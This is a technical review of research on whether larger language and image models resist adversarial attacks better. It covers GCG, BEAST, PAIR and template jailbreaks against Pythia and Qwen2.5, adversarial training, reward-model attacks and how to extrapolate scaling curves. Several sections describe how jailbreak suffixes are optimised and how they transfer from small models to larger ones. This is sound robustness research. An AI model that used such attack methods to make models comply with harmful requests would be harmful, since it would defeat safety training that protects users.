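From the smallest model to the largest, width grows 40-fold, depth sixfold and the classifier's parameter count about 1,500-fold. Parameter count is also a poor measure of the size of the small models' non-embedding layers, because token embeddings make up about 85% of the smallest classifier, compared with about 2% of the largest.

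EleutherAI trained every Pythia model on the same text, about 300 billion tokens, which makes the family unusually good for comparisons. But it used lower learning rates for larger models, and the smallest model saw about 21,000 tokens per parameter while the largest saw 25. The Qwen2.5 models are less uniform. Howe and colleagues estimate that Alibaba trained the 0.5B model on 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on 10.5 trillion. The 3B model is also deeper than the 7B model, with 36 layers rather than 28.

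Some Pythia models have the same number of layers but different widths, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of width. The three smallest all have six layers, the 410M and 1.4B models both have 24, and the 2.8B and 6.9B models both have 32. The 1B and 1.4B models have the same width but differ in depth. These comparisons still involve different learning rates and usually a single pretraining run per size, so they cannot replace a controlled width sweep.

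### Larger models are not reliably harder to attack

Howe and colleagues fine-tuned the models for six tasks with two possible answers each. The models had to decide whether an email is spam (Spam), whether a film review is positive (IMDB), which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful (Helpful) or more harmless (Harmless), whether two passwords match (PasswordMatch) and which of two words is longer (WordLength). In a seventh task, StrongREJECT, chat versions of Qwen2.5 received harmful requests that they should refuse.

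All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the prompt. RandomToken tries random strings. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses the model's gradients to pick a better token at each step. BEAST builds its string one token at a time from the predictions of a small language model.

On IMDB, GCG's median success rate fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to under 20% against the largest. On Spam, it was higher against the 6.7-billion-parameter classifier than against the 123.7-million-parameter one. On WordLength, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam and not clearly on Helpful.

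The differences between sizes were smaller in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia, partly because the range of sizes was narrower. Howe and colleagues also suspect that Qwen2.5's training data matters, since larger models generated much of it.

Attack success rates were measured only on examples that a model handled correctly before the attack. This hardly matters on Spam, where even the smallest Pythia model was right at least 98% of the time. But on StrongREJECT, the 0.5B model initially refused only about 56% of the requests, while the 14B model refused about 98%. The small model may therefore have been attacked on easier requests. Attack success fell steadily with model size, and the true improvement in robustness may be larger than the measured one. The chat models had also had safety training, which Howe and colleagues think explains why the trend was so regular.

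GCG ran for ten steps on IMDB, Spam and PasswordMatch and two on WordLength, Helpful and Harmless, to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%. Because the step counts differ, success rates cannot be compared across tasks, though the direction of the trend can.

Random variation makes the trends harder to see. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024) tested Pythia models of up to about a billion parameters, including copies saved during the last 3% of pretraining. After fine-tuning, the choice of copy or random seed sometimes affected robustness more than doubling the model's size did, and occasionally more than a tenfold increase did.

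The later study fine-tuned each classifier with at least three seeds, but all the seeds for a given size started from the same pretrained model, so the results cannot show how much chance variation in pretraining contributed to the rise on Spam. The study also used the same initial learning rate to fine-tune every size, whereas μP would lower the rate for hidden layers 40-fold from the smallest Pythia model to the largest. μP's rules are for training from scratch, so it is unclear how much this matters in fine-tuning.

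### Attack compute gives smoother curves

Howe and colleagues found much more regular results when they fixed the model and increased the compute spent on the attack. They describe each curve with

log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = a · log₁₀ C + b

where p is the attack success rate, C is the attack compute, and a and b are constants for that model, task and attack. The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, and ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by 10^a.

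Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time. With a slope of a = 1, ten times as much compute raises success to 9.2%, and a hundred times as much raises it to about 50%. With a = 0.5, the same increases raise it to only 3.1% and 9.2%. Extra compute therefore helps the attacker less against a model with a lower slope.

When GCG attacked the Pythia models, *a* generally fell with size on the IMDB, Spam, Helpful and Harmless classifiers but hardly changed on PasswordMatch and WordLength. When BEAST attacked the Spam classifiers, *a* rose with size in both families. So although each model's curve is smooth, robustness does not change smoothly with size, and even the direction of the change can depend on the attack.

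### Equal steps, equal compute or an equal share

Researchers comparing models of different sizes also have to decide what counts as the same attack budget, because one GCG step takes more compute on a larger model.

Suppose GCG tests 128 replacements at each step on a 200-token prompt. A forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, and computing the gradient takes about 6N per token, including its forward pass. Each step therefore takes about (128 × 2 + 6) × 200 × N, or 52,400N operations. The table shows how many steps three compute budgets allow on the smallest and largest Pythia classifiers.

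| Budget for each model | Steps on 7.6 million parameters | Steps on 11.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps | 10 | 10 |
| 6.1 × 10¹⁵ operations | about 15,300 | 10 |
| 0.000029% of pretraining compute | 10 | 10 |

The first and last budgets are equivalent for Pythia because EleutherAI trained every Pythia model on the same number of tokens. Pretraining a model with N parameters takes about 6 × N × 300 billion operations, so N cancels when the compute for an attack is divided by the compute for pretraining. The two budgets differ for Qwen2.5. If Howe and colleagues' estimates are right, the same share of pretraining compute allows 1.7 times as many attack steps on the smallest model, the 0.5B, as on a larger one.

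GCG needed more steps to reach a given success rate on larger Pythia models, but a similar number on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. In both families, attacking larger models always took more total operations. For Qwen2.5, most of the extra operations must come from each step requiring more of them, since the number of steps was about the same.

Equal steps are the best choice for testing whether a larger model is harder to fool with the same search. Equal compute is better for studying an attacker with a fixed amount of hardware, and an equal share is better for studying attackers whose resources grow with the developer's. If a study reports the number of steps and the compute used per step, readers can convert between the three budgets. None of them guarantees that the attack has converged equally well on every model.

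### How much extra compute protects a larger model

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much compute it takes to make chat models comply with harmful requests. They tested the 0.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 on 200 requests, with up to ten steps per attack and ten random seeds. Besides GCG, they used PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request after each failure, and JailBroken, which puts the request into one of eight templates. A separate 8B model judged every answer.

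Each cell lists results for the 0.5B, 3B and 7B models, in that order. Compute is in trillions of operations, and the last column is in thousandths per trillion operations.

| Attack | Success within ten steps | Compute to reach 50% success | Success per unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 99%, 81%, 73% | 20.0, 173.7, 399.7 | 25.6, 3.3, 1.3 |
| PAIR | 99%, 97%, 97% | 15.5, 33.9, 38.9 | 30.6, 15.9, 13.6 |
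| JailBroken | 99%, 98%, 94% | 8.2, 13.4, 22.8 | 59.6, 36.8, 23.0 |

Success per unit of compute fell 19.7-fold for GCG from the smallest model to the largest, but only 2.6-fold for JailBroken. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against gradient attacks that need a lot of compute but poorly against templates that need little.

Most of the 19.7-fold fall in success per unit of compute comes from counting passes through the target model as part of the attack's compute. A GCG step runs about 130 of these passes, and the 7B model is about 15 times as large as the 0.5B model. If attacks on both models had succeeded after the same number of steps, success per unit of compute would still have fallen about 15-fold, excluding the judge's compute. The remaining factor of about 1.3 is close to the fall in success rate from 99% to 73%.

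The judge also explains much of the contrast with JailBroken. A template attack asks the target model for only one answer per step, so the judge uses most of the compute. Because the judge is the same size for every target, compute per step rises much more slowly than target size. If the attacker read the answers personally instead of using a judge, each template attempt would take about 15 times as much compute on the 7B model too, and most of the contrast between 19.7 and 2.6 should disappear.

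The totals do not fit the published compute formula either. By that formula, a judge with 8 billion parameters needs 32 trillion operations to read about 2,000 tokens, yet the reported total for JailBroken to reach 50% success on the smallest model is 8.2 trillion. The success rates, which do not depend on these totals, support the more modest conclusion that size gives some protection against GCG within ten steps and very little against the other two attacks.

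High compute per step also matters less if the attacker can work on a smaller model. Strings that Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized on Qwen2.5-0.5B made Qwen3-8B, a larger and newer model, comply with 15% of the requests. More steps on the small model did not raise this rate much further.

Post-training can have a larger effect than size. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared four stages of Tulu 3, all with 8 billion parameters. GCG succeeded on every request against the base model, but on only 31% after supervised fine-tuning. Success rose to 52% after preference training and 54% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. This range is wider than the difference between Qwen2.5-0.5B and 7B, so a comparison of sizes means little if the models had different safety training.

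### Adversarial training takes fewer examples but more compute

Howe and colleagues also trained their classifiers to resist attacks. In each round, they attacked 200 new examples, added them to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

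Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, so they learned more from each example. But each round took enough extra compute that they used more overall. A developer with few attacked examples, perhaps because people have to write them, would benefit from a larger model, while one who can generate examples automatically but has little compute would do better with a smaller one.

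The training schedule may exaggerate the larger models' advantage per example. Howe and colleagues gradually increased the training attack from 8 to 64 GCG steps and gave larger models fewer rounds, so by the fourth round the largest Pythia model trained on attacks of about 53 steps, while the smallest trained on attacks of about 12. This probably does not explain the whole advantage, because their 2024 post describes the same pattern in models trained on ten-step attacks.

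Even a little adversarial training made larger models more consistently harder to attack than smaller ones. Before adversarial training, an attack using 0.0001% of pretraining compute succeeded about half the time against Pythia on Spam. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. With more adversarial training, models of all sizes improved at similar rates, so those that started out more robust stayed ahead but did not widen the gap.

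Larger models were more robust when the attacker moved the string. After training on strings at the end of the prompt, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness on Spam when the string came 90% of the way through it. Small models improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, models of every size remained vulnerable.

The evidence conflicts on whether large models also generalize better from weak attacks to strong ones. In the 2024 tests, training on random strings helped only the larger models resist GCG. In the later study, the same kind of training helped the small models more, lowering GCG's success against them from above 95% to below 75%. The 2024 tests used models of up to about a billion parameters and ten-step GCG, while the later study used models of up to 11.6 billion parameters and GCG of up to 128 steps. A training method that works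 on a model of one size may therefore not help a model of another size as much.

### Attackers against defenders

Howe and colleagues plotted the compute needed for a 2% attack success rate against the compute spent on adversarial training, with both axes logarithmic. On such a plot, a slope of 1 means that doubling the training compute also doubles the attack compute needed. They give no numerical slopes but report that the slope was below 1 for every model size they studied.

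A slope of 0.5, for example, would mean that 16 times as much adversarial training forces the attacker to use only four times as much compute. If both sides keep doubling their compute on a model of fixed size, the attacker gains an advantage. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attacker used a new attack or put the string in a new place.

Larger models took more compute to attack for a given amount of training compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that, if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will take more compute than defending it. This depends on extrapolating across model sizes, since the defender did not have the advantage with any model in the study.

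The projection's horizontal axis includes compute for adversarial training but not for pretraining, which takes 100,000 times as much compute as the 0.001% used for adversarial training above. A developer who makes a model larger to defend it needs compute for both. The vertical axis shows the compute needed to attack one input, whereas the defender trains once to protect every input. At a 2% success rate, an attacker with 50 different inputs can expect about one success. Each attack step also takes more compute on a larger model, so part of the shift between sizes would occur even if every model needed the same number of steps.

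The slopes therefore support the conclusion that, for these classifiers and attacks at a fixed model size, adding attack compute helps the attacker more than adding adversarial training compute helps the defender. They do not show at what size the defender would gain the advantage, or whether that would happen with a different defence. Howe and colleagues point out that methods that attack internal activations can produce training examples with less compute than GCG, which might make the slopes more favourable to the defender.

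### Misleading examples in the prompt

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue in *Bigger Is Safer* that models with more capacity are more robust at in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. They study a transformer with one layer of simplified attention that predicts numbers from a few examples. An adversary may shift the distribution of tasks by a distance r. For small shifts, they bound the extra error by about r√(k/m), up to a constant, where k is the number of input features and m is the size of an attention head. The shift the model can tolerate would then grow as √m.

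The proof assumes the dependence on m instead of deriving it. The lemma that should supply the factor √(k/m) bounds the model's sensitivity in terms of the examples and the noise level, but does not include m. Head size also often stays fixed as a model gets wider, so even a correct √m law would not predict a benefit from widening such a model.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 published models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model a few labelled examples, flipped some of the labels and recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. The table shows the results for chat versions of Qwen2.5, which labelled texts as safe or unsafe.

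| Model | Head size | Layers | Tolerated share, 4 examples | Tolerated share, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 64 | 24 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 1.5B | 128 | 28 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 3B | 128 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 7B | 128 | 28 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

The paper reports that the tolerated share with four examples follows a power law in parameter count, with an exponent of 0.276 and an R² of 0.999. The values in the table do not support this. The share falls from the 3B model to the 7B model, and a power law fitted to the table's values has an exponent of about 0.19 and an R² of about 0.77.

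Zhang and colleagues attribute the 7B model's lower result to its having fewer layers. But the 1.5B and 7B models have the same head size and number of layers, so by that reasoning they should be equally robust. The 7B model tolerated more flipped labels than the 1.5B model with four examples, but fewer with eight.

Some models tolerate wrong labels on more than half of the examples in the prompt. A model that follows those labels should learn the opposite rule, so one that still answers correctly must be relying on what it already knew about the task. In these cases, the test may be measuring how well a model ignores bad examples, which can be useful but is different from learning robustly from them.

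Across all 21 models, the share of flipped labels a model tolerated correlated strongly with its accuracy on unaltered examples (r = 0.90), and models that could not do the task tolerated almost none. Larger models may therefore look more robust here mainly because they are better at the task. Within the Cerebras-GPT family, the 1.3B model tolerated a smaller share than the 590M model (0.20 against 0.30), although it had the same head size and twice as many layers.

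### Reward models and the size of the search

Reward models show no steady benefit from size. A reward model scores another model's answers, and developers use these scores in training. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested three published reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Some attacks edited a bad answer until it scored higher than a good one. Another attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and counted as a success if the score rose.

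The 3B model was generally the most robust. The sentence attack succeeded more often as size increased, even though the larger models were better at judging unaltered answers. All three came from the same developer and had no known adversarial training, so their results resemble those of Howe and colleagues' undefended classifiers. Three sizes are too few to show whether robustness peaks near 3 billion parameters or the middle model did best by chance.

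In their main tests of reward models, Tamber and colleagues avoided one weakness of attack success rates by removing every prompt on which any model already preferred a bad answer, then attacking all the models on the same 100 prompts.

The evaluation also recorded how many edits each attack needed, using the maximum of 512 when an attack failed. For an attack that made simple spelling and word-order changes to fool a search model, adversarial training lowered the success rate only from 99.7% to 94.8%, but raised the average number of edits from 63 to 161. If attacks on a small and a large language model both succeed almost every time, the number of edits can still show which model was harder to fool.

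A short search can exaggerate such differences. Tamber and colleagues attacked the same search model before and after strong adversarial training, using a smaller and a larger search. The smaller one tried up to 64 variants at each of 128 steps, and the larger one up to 256 at each of 512, 16 times as many in total. Adversarial training seemed to lower the success rate much more under the smaller search, because many of the failed attacks would have succeeded with a longer search. The same could happen when comparing model sizes.

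## Fitting a curve to small models and testing it on a large one

Researchers fit a curve to results from small models and extend it to predict how a large model will respond to an attack. The only real test of the prediction is a larger model that was not used in the fit. Even that test means little if the researchers chose the curve after seeing the large model's result, because some curve will fit if they try enough of them.

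### The procedure

1. Choose the measurement, the attack, the budget and the quantity on the horizontal axis, such as width or parameter count.
2. Choose the form of the curve, and decide how large an error would count as a failed prediction.
3. Train and attack the smaller models, with several seeds at each size.
4. Fit the curve to those models only, and compute a prediction for the largest model with an interval around it.
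5. Record the prediction, then attack the largest model in the same way, checking again that the attack has converged.
6. Compare the result with the prediction and with a simple baseline, such as assuming no change from the largest model in the fit.

Researchers should make the choices in steps 1 and 2 before seeing any results, because choosing afterward lets them pick a prediction that was accurate only by luck. Suppose a researcher measures six quantities, fits two kinds of curve to each, and reports whichever prediction came closest. If each of the twelve predictions had an independent 10% chance of landing near the truth by accident, there would be a 72% chance that at least one did.

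When neither theory nor earlier data determines the form of the curve, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, suggest setting aside the largest few of the models meant for fitting. Suppose a researcher has networks of widths 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 and wants to predict the result at 8,192. The researcher fits each candidate curve to the three narrowest networks, keeps the one that best predicts the result at 2,048, and refits it to all four before making the prediction for 8,192.

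The prediction needs an interval because extending the curve to larger widths magnifies small measurement errors. Suppose measurements from one seed at each of the widths 256, 512 and 1,024 have a standard error of 1 point. A straight line fitted to the three results against the logarithm of width then gives predictions with a standard error of 2.2 points at width 4,096 and 2.9 at 8,192. Four seeds per width would halve these standard errors. Yet *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most existing methods for fitting scaling laws give only a single best curve.

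### Rates need a bounded curve

Robust accuracy and attack success rate can't go below 0% or above 100%, but a sloping straight line eventually does, and so does a rising power law. A logistic curve stays within the limits:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b·log n)))

Here p is the rate, n is the width, and the fit determines a and b. The curve becomes a straight line if the vertical axis shows the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Howe and colleagues also used log odds to describe how attack success changed as attack compute grew. The same step in log odds changes a rate much more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. If doubling the width doubles the odds, a rate of 50% rises to 67%, but a rate of 90% rises only to 95%.

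Some rates level off before they reach 0% or 100%. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, for instance, may have a ceiling of about 90%. The curve needs an extra constant for this ceiling, which is hard to estimate from small models because their accuracy is far below it. Fixing the ceiling in advance, or reporting predictions for several values, is safer.

Counts of zero are also a problem, because if an attack on a model succeeds on none of 500 examples, the log odds of success are minus infinity. Fitting the curve to the counts by maximum likelihood lets the researcher keep that model in the fit without making up a value for its log odds.

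### A line that predicts negative attack success

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 published image models with between 20 million and 2.92 billion parameters. For the average attack success rate (ASR), in percent, they fitted

ASR = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(parameters)

so each tenfold increase in size removes 13.4 points. The line reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters, 12 times the size of the largest model in the study, and then goes negative. At the other end, it exceeds 100% for models with fewer than about 1,200 parameters.

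The table compares the line with a logistic curve that has the same values at the two ends of the measured range.

| Parameters | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 43% | 43% |
| 240 million | 29% | 26% |
| 2.92 billion | 14% | 14% |
| 35 billion | 0% | 7% |
| 350 billion | −13% | 4% |

Within the measured range, the curves differ by less than 3 percentage points, but the individual models scatter much more widely. DINOv2-G, with 1.14 billion parameters, had an attack success rate of 10.3%, while the line predicts 20%. It is therefore hard to choose between the curves using these data, even though their predictions for a model with 350 billion parameters differ by 17 points. The logistic curve may also be wrong, but it predicts only possible success rates.

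Zimmerli and colleagues also extended straight-line fits for training set size to the point where no attack would succeed. They estimated that models trained on images collected from the web would need 7.65 quadrillion images to reach that point, and that other models would need 263 trillion. They conclude that scale alone cannot close the gap in robustness. That may be right, but both figures depend entirely on the choice of a straight line, since a logistic curve never reaches zero.

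The fit also has little to do with worst-case attacks. It averages six categories:

- random changes of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- one set of geometric masks laid over the image
- a second, more varied set of masks
- objects cut out and pasted onto black or patterned backgrounds
- ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital corruption
- ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of the objects

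None of these attacks uses gradients or searches for the perturbation that works best against a particular image and model, and none limits the perturbation's size. Zimmerli and colleagues recorded the highest success rate that any fixed variant reached against each model, which always came from a geometric mask. But this maximum covers only a few variants, and the fitted average does not use it. The researchers name their focus on black-box attacks as a limitation and recommend testing whether the trends hold for gradient-based attacks. Until someone does, the fit cannot predict how a larger model would fare against PGD.

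Averaging success rates across attacks also complicates extrapolation. Against one CLIP model, an image classifier trained on pairs of images and text, random saturation changes succeeded 2.3% of the time and the heaviest circular mask succeeded 69.8% of the time. The first rate can't fall much further. As models improve, more categories will approach zero and the average will flatten, even if progress on the harder masks continues at the same pace. Fitting a separate bounded curve to each attack category would avoid this.

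Finally, the 36 models differ in architecture, training method and data as well as size. Larger models tended to have more training data (correlation 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues included both model size and amount of data in one fit, the benefit of ten times as much data fell from 3.2 points to 0.5. The benefit of ten times as many parameters fell only from 13.4 points to 12.5, but neither fit isolates the effect of width.

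### Why a margin is easier to extrapolate than a pass rate

A pass rate counts only whether each example survives the attack, so it can stay near zero while the network steadily improves. A margin, such as log(r/ε), also measures how far each example is from the threshold between surviving and failing. Here r is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes a correct prediction, and ε is the largest size the attack allows. The margin is positive if the example survives the attack and negative if it doesn't.

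In the invented example below, the average margin rises by 1 each time the width doubles. Margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the test set has 1,000 examples.

| Width | Average margin | Share surviving | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | −4 | 0.003% | 0.03 |
| 512 | −3 | 0.13% | 1.3 |
| 1,024 | −2 | 2.3% | 23 |
| 8,192 | 1 | 84% | 841 |

A researcher who counts survivors in the three narrow networks would probably find none in the first, one or two in the second, and about 23 in the third. It would be hard to predict the 841 survivors at width 8,192 from those counts. Even with the exact survival rates, a logistic curve through the three points predicts 99.8% at that width, which is too high. But the average margin has a standard error of only 0.03 at each width, and a straight line through the three averages predicts a margin of 1 ± 0.18 at width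 8,192. This corresponds to a survival rate between 79% and 88%.

This works so well because the example assumes that margins grow steadily and keep the same spread. With real networks, the researcher should check the spread at each width and track a low percentile, since the average can rise while the margins of the most vulnerable examples stay the same. The margin should be a distance rather than a difference between output scores, because the scale of those scores can change with width. If an attack finds no successful perturbation for some examples, the researcher has only a lower limit on r for them, and the median is then a better summary than the average.

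Bartoldson and colleagues used the same idea in their scaling law for CIFAR-10, predicting the loss under attack first and then converting it to accuracy. Fort also replaced a rate with a continuous quantity, t_max, the target length at which the attack gets 50% of the tokens right. He notes that the choice of 50% is arbitrary. It can affect comparisons if the fitted curves differ in steepness. In his formula, the attack still gets 90% of the tokens right at a length of t_max divided by 9^(1/α), where α is the steepness. If two models both had a t_max of 120 tokens, but α was 2 for one and 4 for the other, their 90% thresholds would be 40 and 69 tokens. Extrapolating both the 50% and 90% thresholds would show whether the trend depends on the choice.

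### Extrapolating the attack multiplier in Pythia

Fort's attack multiplier, κ, is the number of output tokens that an attacker can dictate for each token vector under attack. In the three smallest Pythia models he tested, κ is 24.2, 36.2 and 70.1 at embedding dimensions of 512, 768 and 1,024. Fort also published the values for two larger models, so predicting them from these three is only an exercise, but it shows how well three points can support a prediction.

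Fort's bit-counting argument implies that κ is proportional to d_model. A least-squares fit of κ = c·d_model gives c = 0.0589. Fitting the exponent as well, with κ = C·d_model^α fitted to the logarithms, gives α = 1.5. The table shows the predictions from both fits, with 95% intervals based on how far the three points scatter around each curve.

| | d_model = 2,048 | d_model = 2,560 |
|---|---|---|
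| Proportional fit | 121 (41 to 200) | 151 (57 to 244) |
| Free power law | 182 (0.8 to 39,000) | 254 (0.5 to 137,000) |
| Measured | 128.4 ± 3.7 | 104.9 ± 2.2 |

The proportional fit is 6% too low at 2,048 and 44% too high at 2,560. The free power law is 42% too high at 2,048 and predicts 2.4 times the measured value at 2,560. Its intervals contain the measured values only because they are extremely wide. Fitting two constants to three points leaves almost no information about how far a new model might lie from the curve.

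The reported errors are far too small to explain most of these misses. The proportional prediction misses the measured value by about two reported errors at 2,048 and by 21 at 2,560. The free power law misses by 14 and 68 reported errors, respectively. The reported errors reflect how precisely Fort measured κ in one model, not how much κ varies between models. An interval for the free power law based on them alone would run from 214 to 302 at 2,560, well above the measured 104.9.

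Differences between the models matter much more. The local scaling exponents between successive models are 0.99, 2.30, 0.87 and −0.91. The exponent of 2.30 comes from the step between 768 and 1,024 dimensions, where the number of layers also doubles from 12 to 24. The 410M model was also trained on deduplicated text, while the 1.4B and 2.8B models come from an earlier release of Pythia. The free power law includes the jump at 1,024 in the trend and extrapolates it to larger models.

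Fixing the exponent limits how much one unusual model can distort the prediction. If κ at 1,024 dimensions had been 10% higher, the free power law's predictions would rise by 18% at 2,048 and 21% at 2,560, while the proportional fit's predictions would rise by only 6%.

The theory behind the fixed exponent could be wrong, but a moderate error would have little effect over this range. If the true exponent were 0.8, extending a proportional curve from 1,024 to 2,560 dimensions would overestimate κ by 20%. Over a 64-fold increase in dimension, the same error would overestimate κ by a factor of 2.3.

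The baseline, which assumes that κ stays at 70.1, has an error of 45% at 2,048 dimensions, much worse than the proportional fit, but its 33% error at 2,560 is better than the fit's. Fort's alternative estimate of κ for the 1.4B model, about 119, would make the proportional prediction at 2,048 almost exact but would not change the error at 2,560. Two test points are too few to establish how well the proportional law predicts.

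### A successful prediction about training

Researchers have had more success predicting when training a large model will fail. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) begins with failures that other teams had seen only in very large models. In one, which occurred in an image model with 22 billion parameters, the attention scores grow until each token attends to a single other token, and training breaks down.

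Wortsman and colleagues found that small language models fail in the same way if the learning rate is high enough. Normalizing the queries and keys, which had fixed the problem in the large model, also fixed it in small ones. With this change, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3. They also reproduced a different failure, in which the output scores drift towards very negative values, in a model with 2.4 million parameters at a learning rate of 0.1. The small penalty used to stop this drift in large-scale training worked there too.

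They then used small models to predict a failure that had not yet happened:

1. They trained models of several sizes at several learning rates, without normalizing the queries and keys.
2. After 2,000 steps, they recorded the largest attention score in the first layer.
3. They noticed that every run with a score above 10,000 later diverged.
4. For each learning rate, they fitted a quadratic curve to these scores as model size grew.
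5. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curve crossed 10,000 at the next size, 4.8 billion parameters.
6. They trained that model, and it diverged. Its largest attention score was also close to the predicted value.

Scores measured well before step 2,000 were uninformative, and measuring well after it was too late because the unstable runs had already diverged.

A separate experiment supported the threshold. Wortsman and colleagues forced the attention scores in a network with 10 million parameters to reach chosen values. The loss began to worsen when the scores reached about 1,000. At 10,000, the network did worse than one with no attention or feedforward layers.

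Trends in small models also revealed a poorly documented problem. As models and learning rates grew, typical gradients shrank toward 10⁻⁸, the constant that the AdamW optimizer adds to the denominator of each update to avoid dividing by zero. Once gradients are that small, the constant makes the updates too small. Lowering it to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made training diverge.

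Adversarial sensitivity lacks several things that made these predictions possible. Wortsman and colleagues had one internal quantity closely tied to the failure, and a threshold that held across model sizes. They only had to predict which side of the threshold a model would fall on, so they could tolerate a moderate error in the curve. The input gradient is probably the nearest equivalent for robustness, but it describes only small perturbations, and nobody has shown that one threshold separates robust from vulnerable models at every width.

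They could also reproduce the large model's failure in a small one by raising the learning rate. No known setting makes a narrow network vulnerable in the way a wide one would be. A larger perturbation budget makes any network easier to attack, but it may not expose the weaknesses that a wide network would have.

The measurement was also simpler, because a forward pass gives the largest attention score directly, whereas measured robustness depends partly on how well the attack searched.

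In their main experiments, Wortsman and colleagues increased width and depth together. When they varied them separately, the final loss's sensitivity to the learning rate grew faster with depth than with width. The loss was also easier to extrapolate when width and depth grew together, so a series of models that varies only width may explain the effect of width more clearly but predict the behavior of large models less reliably.

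### Curves that change slope

All these methods assume that the trend in small models continues. Caballero and colleagues propose a curve for trends that don't, made of several power laws joined smoothly together. With one change of slope, or break, it is

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/x₁)^(1/τ))^(−c₁τ)

where x is the scale, y is the measurement and a is the limit that y approaches. On logarithmic axes, with a subtracted, the slope is about −c₀ well below x₁ and −(c₀ + c₁) well above it. A small τ makes the change sudden. Setting c₀ to zero gives a curve that starts flat, for example at the error rate of random guessing, and begins to fall only near x₁.

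A forecast can be far off if the fitted curve misses a break. Suppose a is zero, c₀ is 0.1, c₁ is 0.4 and there is a sharp break at width 1,000. From width 1,000 to 16,000, y falls to 25% of its value at width 1,000, but a power law fitted to networks narrower than that would predict a fall to only 76%.

Caballero and colleagues tested the curve on published results for many tasks. They fitted it to the results at smaller scales and used it to predict those at larger scales. It gave the best predictions on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, while the next best of four other forms did so on 14% and 10%. These comparisons varied the amount of training data, not width.

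The paper includes one test on adversarial robustness. It uses published error rates for adversarially trained image classifiers under a 20-step PGD attack, plotted against the compute for one forward pass. Caballero and colleagues report that the curve predicted the held-out results accurately. That is encouraging, but the test covers only one dataset and one attack, and compute depends on other aspects of model size as well as width. They also did not compare the curve with alternative curves on these data.

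Another of their examples does vary width. In transformers trained to translate, the test loss falls, rises and falls again as the embedding dimension grows, a pattern called double descent. A researcher whose widest model lay on the rising part would wrongly predict that still wider models do worse. A simple power law can't represent this shape. The example shows that not every property changes in one direction with width, but it concerns ordinary loss, so it doesn't show that robustness follows the same pattern.

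The extra flexibility requires more data, because a curve with one break has six constants and a curve with two has nine. The five Pythia values of κ are therefore too few to fit even one break. Caballero and colleagues found that results vary more between seeds when plotted against parameter count than against something like the amount of training data. For some of GPT-3's language tasks, seven model sizes were enough to predict an eighth, but many other tasks would have needed considerably more.

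Even a careful fit can't predict a sharp break that lies well beyond the fitted range. Caballero and colleagues showed this with small transformers learning to add four-digit numbers. Performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples, and they could predict the rest of the curve only after including runs with at least 720. When they simulated the same curve without noise, as if they had unlimited seeds, they still needed points up to 415, almost exactly at the break. An interval computed from narrow networks covers the uncertainty in the curve's constants and the scatter around it, but not the chance that the curve changes at larger widths.

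### Signs that an extrapolation has failed

| Failure | Effect on the prediction | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| The training regime changes with width | The curve joins networks that learned in different ways | The best learning rate or the size of activations drifts with width, or wide networks fall behind early in training |
| The attack is weaker on large models | The large model looks more robust than it is | More steps keep lowering its robust accuracy, or perturbations made on a small model beat direct attacks |
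| The rate saturates | Large changes in robustness barely move the rate | Most results lie within a few points of a limit, while margins or the number of attack steps still change |
| Width is confused with total size | The curve credits width with effects of depth or data | Models of equal width but different depth or training data give very different results |
| There are too few seeds | A chance difference becomes part of the slope | Leaving out one model or seed changes the exponent substantially |
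| The researcher picks the statistic after seeing the results | A lucky match looks like a successful forecast | No record of the plan exists from before the test, or other reasonable measurements from the same runs miss |
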